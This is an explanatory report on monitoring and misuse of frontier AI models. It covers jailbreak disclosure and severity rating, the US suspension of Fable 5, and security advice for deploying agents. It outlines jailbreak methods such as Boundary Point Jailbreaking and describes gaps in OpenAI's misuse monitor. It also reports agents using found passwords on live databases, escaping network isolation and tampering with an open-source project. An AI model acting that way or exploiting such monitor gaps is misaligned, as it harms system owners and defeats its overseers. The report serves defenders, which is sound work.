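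The Russian-speaking criminal never got the unreleased model. The activist did more damage, stealing party donors' details and building a search engine that looked up a political movement's supporters by name. A tool rotated the activist's work among several stolen keys so that the work blended in with the normal traffic of the keys' owners.

Anthropic doesn't give the time from first misuse to detection for each case, but the durations it does give are long compared with the time the attacks took. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that takes three weeks to catch such an attacker can limit the number of victims, but it is too late to protect the first victims' data.

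All these operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and says their safeguards made such work much harder. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Fable 5 had been available to the public for only part of the summer and the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic could detect. Attackers may also have preferred the older models because those models blocked less.

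The National (2026) quotes a social media user who responded to the report by complaining that Anthropic publishes things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair about Claude's role, because outsiders can't read the attackers' conversations with it, but they can check some of the attacks. Microsoft had already described in July how the Russian spies infected hotel guests' devices over Wi-Fi, which supports Anthropic's account of that attack.

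OpenAI's autumn reports cover other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, probably to train a competing model. The earliest activity that OpenAI found was in the first week of July, twelve to thirteen weeks before publication, but the campaign may have started earlier. A successful copy would also be a security problem, because OpenAI couldn't monitor the people who used it. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published a week later, describes Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns that used fake journalists and a fake think tank.

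The Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a criminal who had a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI, the first such case it had found. The criminal planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, and Google writes that its discovery "may have prevented" this. The group investigates attacks at hacked companies as well as misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, so it has evidence that a developer watching only its own accounts would lack. The exploit was real, but Google inferred that AI helped write it, so the case is weaker evidence about AI misuse than one in which the developer has the attacker's conversations.

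### Watching the agent itself

Account monitoring looks for users with bad intentions, so it can miss an agent that does harm while working for an honest user. Suppose the appointment company asks Astra to remove duplicate records from a test database, but Astra finds a password for the live database and starts deleting records there. Account monitoring might not flag this because the request was harmless and the account has a clean history.

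OpenAI has a separate monitor meant for such cases, in which the model causes harm the user didn't ask for. It reads the user's messages and the model's answers, written reasoning and actions. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, but the record of actions would still show the deletions in the live database.

The monitor runs alongside the agent, so actions don't have to wait for approval. But this means Astra could delete some of the live records before the monitor detects a potentially severe problem and pauses the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether to let it continue with the monitor still on.

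Coverage depends on how the customer connects to Astra. Customers' programs send requests to OpenAI's models through interfaces such as the Responses API and the Chat Completions API.

| Interface | What the monitor can see | Can it pause the task? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The whole conversation | Yes, and in some products the user can resume it |
| Responses API, with saved reasoning or a lasting connection | The whole conversation | Yes, but the user can't resume it |
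| Responses API, with neither | Each request separately | No, though it can send the customer an alert |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because OpenAI doesn't use this monitor there | No |

The third row has the same weakness as a classifier that reads one request at a time. If Astra finds the password in one request and uses it in the next, the monitor can't connect the two. OpenAI leaves out the Chat Completions API because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. That makes long autonomous tasks less likely, but a customer's program could still carry out commands that Astra writes as ordinary text. A company that wants an agent to work on live systems would be safer with one of the first two options.

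### The dispute over keeping data

Many businesses have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer deletes their requests and the model's answers after processing them. The developer therefore can't connect a business's requests on Monday with its requests on Friday.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that reached the models through other companies' cloud services. It planned to use the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find and reduce false positives. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train models on it. It also promised to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. The exceptions were safety investigations and legal obligations, according to Anthropic's help pages at the time.

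Customers could not opt out, and the rule overrode agreements they had already negotiated, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their objections. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may read some businesses' data, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A promise not to train on the data doesn't help a law firm that isn't allowed to show it to Anthropic's staff.

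Forrester also noted that the 30 days matched the period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government access were now closely related. But Forrester describes the order as a voluntary arrangement for sharing models before release, so the matching number is little reason to think that officials would see customers' conversations.

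Anthropic's own cases show why a developer needs to keep data long enough to compare activity over weeks. A 30-day record would cover the three weeks in which an attacker used one stolen key, and would only just cover the activist's month of requests. But the attackers in those cases used older models, for which eligible customers could keep their zero-retention agreements, so the cases aren't evidence that the new rule has caught anyone.

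On 19 August, OpenAI announced a compromise called Private Safety Processing, which it describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's rule. Under OpenAI's system, the customer stores the conversations, and OpenAI's automated systems search related conversations for signs of misuse. If they find something, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem and uses these to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the conversation, for instance to appeal.

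Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse and stolen credentials over a rolling period and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn, and promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. Members of its programme for vetted defenders must still let Anthropic retain their data, which is reasonable because their models block fewer requests.

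Both compromises suit an honest company that has lost a key or employs a dishonest worker, because its security team knows the staff and can judge a flag better than an outsider. They work less well if the customer is a front for attackers, since the alert then warns the attackers. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal. But it has to decide whether to suspend access without reading the conversation, and a label such as "exploit development, high severity" would fit both the thief's work and the tester's.

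Zero retention in these systems can also now mean that the customer keeps the data. In its documentation, OpenAI requires customers who use Private Safety Processing with zero retention to set up storage that they control, so they have to protect a record that might not have existed before. An attacker who rotates among keys stolen from several companies, as the activist did, would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage. Neither developer explains in its announcement whether its system could combine those parts.

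## Handling a reported bypass and updating a released model

Monitoring catches some people who get past a model's safeguards, and developers also learn about bypasses from researchers who look for them. Suppose a researcher finds that a public model will write a script to collect the clinics' patient records if she describes the appointment software as a classroom exercise. She sends the developer her prompt and the model's answer.

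The developer's staff run the prompt several times and in different wordings, because a model's answers vary and the one she got may have been a fluke. Then they give the same task to other public models without the trick. If those models write an equally good script, the bypass gives a thief little that wasn't already available. Staff use this comparison and tests of how widely the trick works to rate how serious the bypass is. If it is serious, they may restrict the model within hours while they work on a fix, but a minor bypass can wait for the next update.

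The fix is often a retrained classifier. Before installing it, staff check that it stops the reported bypass without weakening the safeguards elsewhere or blocking too many honest users. They then tell the researcher, the model's users and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. If the new classifier proves too strict, they narrow it later.

Developers should expect to repair bypasses repeatedly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long it takes to find a prompt that works, so repairs can still make attacks slower and more expensive.

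### Where researchers can report a bypass

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, accepted, at most, reports of ordinary security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

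Google prefers that people report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it, which the developer's staff need to reproduce the bypass. Anthropic's general bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but the company gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem.

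Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is a separate scheme for universal jailbreaks. Participants can submit reports at any time and get free access to a test version with the same classifiers as the company's latest model, so their findings should apply to the safeguards the public uses.

The bounties have a drawback for researchers, who must sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but once it is fixed, secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation.

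Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has better terms, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company launched the programme after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains the difference.

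### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the US think tank CNAS.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. CNAS notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

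Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for almost three weeks.

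### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the administration issued the directive after Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and take the model offline. Its concern was reasonable because Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release without them. Officials couldn't yet be sure how much the bypass unlocked, and if it unlocked a lot, each day of delay would have given attackers more time to use it.

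Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the few flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

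Anthropic also objected to the precedent of recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It had told the public at launch that such jailbreaks were unavoidable, and it argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

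*Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reports that one outside expert, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, took Anthropic's side. Moussouris says that she was the only person outside the dispute who had read the research, and that the supposed jailbreak was the prompt "Fix this code". An honest programmer would ask the same way, but the prompt's simplicity isn't reassuring in itself, because any thief could have typed it too if it had unlocked something dangerous. The seriousness of the bypass depends on what the model produced.

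Anthropic gave a fuller account of this on 30 June. In one case, Fable 5 had found a flaw and also written code demonstrating how to exploit it, which the 12 June statement does not mention. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

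This is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because one demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but its announcement doesn't describe any attempt to use it on harder targets. Fable 5's classifiers should have blocked exploit writing, so the safeguards did fail in that case, even if the failure did no harm.

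The directive was a poor match for the problem. It covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer safeguards and didn't need a bypass. If Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, the directive would have cut off a foreign hospital's security team from Fable 5 but let an American criminal keep using it. Based on evidence made public since, repairing the classifier would have been enough, though officials knew less on 12 June.

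CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to set up a permanent process for handling reported bypasses. Their staff would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other developers' models and rate the danger before the government chose a response. Responses would range from a patch or identity checks to, in the worst cases, ending public access. In June, the government went straight to ending public access, and Anthropic published its comparison with other models after the shutdown.

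### The repair and its side effects

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, and attackers can look for another. In February 2026, the UK AISI developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that automates the search. As CNAS explains it, the attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses and distorts them at random until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score to tell whether a change to the attack text has helped. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion while improving the text, until the attack works on undistorted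 prompts.

An attacker can run the same search against a repaired classifier, so developers should look for new tricks that work on each new version, as well as checking that it stops the old ones. They also need regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The invented results below are for the classroom-exercise trick.

| Test | Old classifier | New classifier |
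|---|---|---|
| The reported trick | Blocks 5% | Blocks 99% |
| Reworded versions of the trick | Blocks 8% | Blocks 70% |
| Jailbreaks that the developer had fixed earlier | Blocks 98% | Blocks 91% |
| Harmless coding sessions | Flags 1.0% | Flags 1.5% |

A developer that ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the repair had succeeded. A thief who rewords the trick still gets through 30% of the time, and retraining has made the classifier worse at stopping older jailbreaks. It would also interrupt 5,000 more harmless coding sessions per million than before.

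For the real classifier, Anthropic's announcement gives only the first of these four results. It warns of extra false positives in coding work but does not give a number, so customers could not judge whether the repair was worth the extra false positives.

Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give government testers early access to its most advanced models and assign technical staff to work with the testers. When it identifies a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and share the new safeguard so that they can test it independently. It will also provide computing power for government research and let officials see its threat reports before publication. Anthropic doesn't say whether officials demanded any of this in return for lifting the controls.

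### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about the bypass without an agreed way to measure how serious it was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below.

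The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four criteria and adds up the scores. The last column of the table applies the criteria to the classroom-exercise trick, assuming that the researcher has posted it online and that other public models will write an equally good script without the trick.

| Criterion | What scores low | What scores high | The classroom-exercise trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | Zero, because other models write the script |
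| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack | High, if it works on other software too |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | High, because one prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public | High, because anyone can read the post |

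The trick is broad, easy and public, but its rating is CJS-0. Under Anthropic's rules, scoring stops when capability gain is zero, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools doesn't make the attacker more dangerous.

The rule makes sense only if the person doing the rating has looked hard for a gain. Staff who tested the trick only on the appointment software would not notice if the same words also got the model to write exploits for a hardened browser. In that case, the trick would resemble one of Anthropic's examples of a critical jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, contrasts that example with a CJS-0 example that uses a standard database attack found in many tutorials.

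The total sets a minimum level, which staff can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon. The minimum prevents a developer from overruling an inconvenient total, but the developer still chooses the scores that go into it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testers and so have a reason to understate severity.

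A rating can also fall without anyone repairing anything. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have rated high, because no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

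Developers can therefore spend less time on jailbreaks that no longer matter. But a falling rating isn't evidence that a model's safeguards have improved, and a competitor that releases a powerful model with weak safeguards can lower the ratings of jailbreaks that work on other developers' models.

### Whether other developers use the scale

Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped Anthropic develop the scale, but so far only Anthropic appears to have used it to describe a release. It did so in September, when it claimed that testers had found no critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

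Jailbreak ratings may be adopted more widely through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, the Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system considers what a jailbreak adds to a user's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, but the proposal doesn't commit the Forum's members to rating jailbreaks of their own models this way.

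CNAS suggested four criteria in June, before Anthropic's draft appeared. One of them, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that gets a single answer from one that keeps working through a conversation or an agent's long task. Anthropic's scale doesn't score depth separately, although depth can matter a lot. The UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, got answers to single questions long before it got the model through several steps of an attack.

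Another candidate is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security organisation OWASP is developing. It also covers other weaknesses, such as tampering with a model's training data. A Resilient Cyber article proposes moving Anthropic's scale to OWASP or a similar body, because people may not trust ratings from the companies whose models are at fault. Its author is a founding member of the OWASP project and so has a stake in the outcome, but companies do have a conflict of interest when they rate flaws in their own models.

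The article also warns against relying on severity alone. Anthropic based its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies have long used to rate flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed, and the US government has stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on these scores. Jailbreak ratings similarly leave out what the model can access. A jailbreak that works on a clinic's customer service chatbot could do far more damage if the clinic gave the same model access to its live records, but the jailbreak's CJS level would be the same.

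### Faster repairs and narrower classifiers

Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to attack a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A first measure could be crude, because a classifier that blocks too much for a day does less harm than letting such an attack continue.

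Some methods let developers quickly block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's argument that repairs take long-term work. Developers can also learn from each other's examples, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members share.

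Users need to know about repairs too. If the appointment company's programmers find on 1 July that the model has stopped helping them debug, they may spend hours looking for a fault in their own code. With a dated change log, they could see that the developer installed a new classifier that day. Giving a reason for each refusal also helps, but it makes the safeguard visible. In a June notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses.

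The clearest published measurement of a safeguard becoming less strict comes from biology. On 7 August, 59 days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A developer could get the same reduction by switching off most of the classifier, so it is a sign of progress only alongside a test of how many dangerous requests the new version still catches.

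Repair time is harder to establish. Anthropic announced its new cyber classifier 18 days after the directive, but it doesn't say when it first learned of the bypass or when the classifier was ready, and it spent part of that time in talks with the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, notify every affected developer and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's process, but the tool works only if developers respond.

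Outside tests can show how well safeguards hold after a repair. On 29 July, four weeks after Fable 5 returned, the safety organisation FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The researchers tested all four under the same conditions, so the comparison between developers is fair, but they didn't test Fable 5 without its new classifier, so the result doesn't show how much the repair contributed. A model that withstands one test may also still be vulnerable to other attacks. Five days after the leaderboard was published, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found a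 universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

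## What organisations using these models need to do

A model's developer can pause a conversation or close an account, but it often can't tell whether a password an agent has found opens a test server or a live hospital database. The organisation deploying the model is better placed to know, because it decides what the model can reach. Its other duties depend on who sends the requests. If they come from customers of its product, it has to prevent one customer's abuse from getting the others cut off from the model. If its own staff run agents on its systems, it has to limit the damage an agent can do.

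### Products that pass on customers' requests

Suppose the appointment company adds a chat assistant built on OpenAI's models to its software, and 50,000 patients use it. One of them is a thief who asks it for attack code. Every request reaches OpenAI through the company's account, so OpenAI can't tell the thief from the other patients. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds. The other 49,999 patients would then lose the assistant too.

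The company can avoid this by attaching an end-user identifier to each request, a code that stands for the person who sent it. OpenAI can then restrict only that person, after a human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells companies to hash the person's email address or internal user number, so that the code doesn't reveal who they are. But a plain hash of a patient number gives little privacy, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The appointment company should therefore mix a secret key into the calculation.

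The company has to keep the code the same across requests and send it separately through each of OpenAI's interfaces. Anthropic and Meta accept similar codes, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the documentation for a service that forwards requests to several developers. Vercel suggests using a session code for visitors who haven't signed in. But the thief could get a new code by starting a new session, so a company whose assistant could help an attacker should make users sign in.

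OpenAI's restriction for suspicious cyber activity lasts up to seven days, and the company using the models can appeal before it ends. For dangerous requests about biology or chemistry, OpenAI may block the code from its models completely, and it can't currently reverse such a block. In both cases, that company has to stop the thief from opening another account.

Identifiers are optional, and each one covers a single company's product. A thief who splits an attack among three companies' assistants has three unrelated identifiers. OpenAI doesn't report in its documentation how many abusers identifiers have helped it find, so companies have to judge their value without that figure. There is still a good case for using them, because a company only has to add one field to each request.

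The company also needs terms of use that let it close an abuser's account, and someone to act on warnings. OpenAI can send notices about an identifier straight to the company's support or investigation team, which can look up the account and read the person's requests. The company should also publish an address for abuse reports, since a clinic may notice misuse that no classifier has flagged. Product limits, such as a daily cap on messages, help too. A cap inconveniences honest users little because a patient can book an appointment in a few messages, while building an exploit usually takes a long exchange.

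OpenAI forbids customers to use its Daybreak programme for customer-facing applications, so the company must keep the tester's trusted access out of this product and should switch it on only in a separate, internal project.

### Agents on an organisation's own systems

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from five countries published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The other agencies include CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC).

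In one of the guide's invented cases, an organisation uses an agent to install security patches and gives it write access to most files. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. It didn't need access to the logs to install patches. Better instructions might have prevented the deletion, but removing that access would have made it impossible.

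The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, so that anyone reading the records can tell its actions from those of staff and other agents. Its credentials should expire when the job ends, which leaves a thief less time to use them. Systems should also check the agent's permission for every action instead of only at the start. The agencies refer readers to NIST's guidance on zero trust, an approach in which systems verify each request even if it comes from inside the organisation's network.

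On 20 August, after several incidents with AI agents, the UK NCSC published interim advice. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. The agent should then run in a sandbox that blocks all network connections except those on an approved list. A proxy, a program between the agent and other systems, can add a password to the agent's request without exposing the password to the agent.

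People have to decide in advance which actions need human approval, because an agent left to decide may not ask for it. The joint guide suggests requiring approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Requiring approval for every action would be impractical. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends a minute on each, the review takes almost 17 hours, and a tired reviewer is likely to approve whatever appears.

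Organisations should keep logs where the agent can't alter them, and record network traffic as well as the agent's own account of its work. Someone has to receive alerts and be able to stop the agent at once. Ending the agent's program may not be enough, so the UK NCSC also wants a quick way to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and attacking a hospital's software does not seem to be one. But in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also encouraged organisations to use AI in cyber defence, starting with lower-risk uses. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice if it first makes the work less risky, for instance by testing a copy of the software that contains no real patient data.

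### How much evidence supports the advice

The agencies concede that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible" with existing tests. Much of their advice is therefore based on expert judgement and experience with human users and ordinary software.

Clear instructions have the best experimental evidence. In the UK AISI's simulation, a more explicit ban on internet access prevented nearly all of Astra's attacks on outside targets. But the ban didn't stop every attack, and the result comes from one model in one simulation, so the UK NCSC is right to warn organisations not to rely on prompts alone.

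Most of the evidence for network isolation comes from cases where it failed. A working block would probably have prevented the break-ins by Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's agents got around the one meant to contain them. Organisations therefore need to test their barriers as well as install them.

There is some evidence that human review helps limit damage. In a British safety assessment in July, researchers counted 19 instances in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The most serious was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source project. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports the UK AISI's view that human review and good security practice limited the damage. This view is an interpretation of a few incidents, with no comparison group.

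Checking actions automatically before they run also looks promising, since OpenAI's auto-review system recognised most of the dangerous actions in records of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on auto-review instead of giving the agent full access.

Monitoring after the fact need not overwhelm staff. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from its own red-teaming, and none at the highest level. But the number of alerts doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

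The joint guide cites no measurement of how much harm separate identities and short-lived credentials prevent. Still, the agents used captured credentials in the July attack on OpenAI's own systems, which is a good reason to adopt both measures. The UK NCSC's suggestion to run early trials during office hours is also a matter of judgement, and its only drawback is some loss of speed.

### A hospital group tests its patient portal

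Suppose a hospital group's programmers wrote its patient portal, the website where patients read their test results. The portal sends bookings to an appointment company's software. The group wants an agent to search the portal for flaws and prove each one with a working exploit.

OpenAI lists exploit validation under Daybreak Red, so the group applies for Red and plans to use GPT-6 Astra. With Blue alone, Astra would keep its standard safeguards, and the group would need another model, such as GPT-6 Sol. Even after approval, the safeguards don't loosen until an administrator enables Daybreak, which the administrator does only for three testers and one internal project.

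**Authorisation.** OpenAI's approval does not give anyone permission to attack the portal. The group owns the portal, so its chief information officer signs a document authorising the test and naming the systems, dates, testers, permitted actions and people who can stop it. The appointment software runs on its maker's servers, so the group asks that company for written permission. Until permission arrives, the testers stop at the point where the portal passes a booking to that software.

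**Scope.** The testers tell the agent which copy of the portal to attack and what it must never touch, including live systems, medical devices and the appointment company's servers. They enforce the same limits in the network settings. They repeat the limits to the agent during long tasks, because software that shortens the agent's record of earlier work may remove them.

**Environment.** The agent works on a copy of the portal filled with invented patient records. The testers install the agent's tools beforehand and remove live passwords from the code. The copy can't reach the hospitals' network or the open internet, and the only outside connection is to OpenAI. At the strictest of the UK NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the model runs locally with no outside connection. The group can't meet that level with Astra because it runs on OpenAI's servers. Before the first run, a tester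 tries to reach a live system from inside the sandbox and confirms that the attempt fails.

**Approval points.** The testers set these rules before the agent starts.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the source code or send ordinary requests to the copy | It goes ahead, and the system records it |
| Install a tool or run an exploit that may crash the copy | A tester has to approve it first |
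| Use a password it has found | The agent waits while a tester checks what the password opens |
| Connect to an address outside the scope | The network blocks it and alerts the testers |
| Change its own permissions or the logs | The system refuses, because the agent's account has no right to do either |

If the system that checks these actions stops working, the agent has to wait, which OpenAI's documentation calls failing closed. Otherwise, the agent could take any action listed in the table's middle rows unchecked whenever that system broke down.

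**Discovered flaws.** On the second day, the agent finds that the portal doesn't check whether a test result belongs to the logged-in patient. A tester reproduces the flaw, the programmers write a patch, and the tester reruns the exploit to confirm that it no longer works. The group installs the patch on the live portal through its usual process. It also searches the live portal's records for anyone who has tried result numbers one after another, since a real thief may have found the flaw first.

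The agent then finds a second flaw, in an open-source library that the portal uses. The group can't fix the official version, so it reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and turns off the affected feature until a patch arrives. Only the three testers can open the folder with the exploits, and they delete each exploit once they no longer need it for testing.

### When the developer stops the task

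On the third day, the agent finds an old password that the testers missed and tries it on the live database. The network blocks the attempt, which also triggers OpenAI's monitor for harm the user didn't ask for. The group's software then receives an error message that the conversation has ended.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises customers to send no further actions from that conversation and not to retry it automatically. The testers save the records and compare what the agent did with what they had authorised. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so the group restores the copy from a backup. It also changes the old password, even though the network blocked its use.

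Because the group uses the API, the testers have to start a new conversation, and should do so only after removing what stopped the previous one. For products that let the user resume a paused task, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises leaving the task stopped if the user can't decide whether continuing is appropriate.

The group has also asked OpenAI to send alerts to its security team. It must set these up separately for the API and for ChatGPT and Codex workspaces. The first message contains only an alert number, and the group's software has to fetch the details. The details may not include a reason, particularly for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The agent may still be running after an alert about a successful block, and OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete history. The group therefore needs its own logs and its own way to stop the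 agent.

A cyber safeguard might also block the group's work by mistake. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks customers who report repeated blocks to include the exact message, the model, the time, the request number and a short description without passwords or confidential data. The reply to an appeal may not explain much. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer of ordinary business software complained that the reply didn't identify the prompt that had triggered a warning. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the group shouldn't rely on a quick, successful appeal when scheduling an urgent test.

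### When the model is no longer available

A model can become unavailable with little warning, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. Other models have a published removal date. OpenAI, for example, will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027. Access rules can also change while a model stays available. OpenAI kept Astra's standard safeguards on for all Blue users in one November version of its terms, but loosened them in a later version for Blue users in organisations that also have Red approval.

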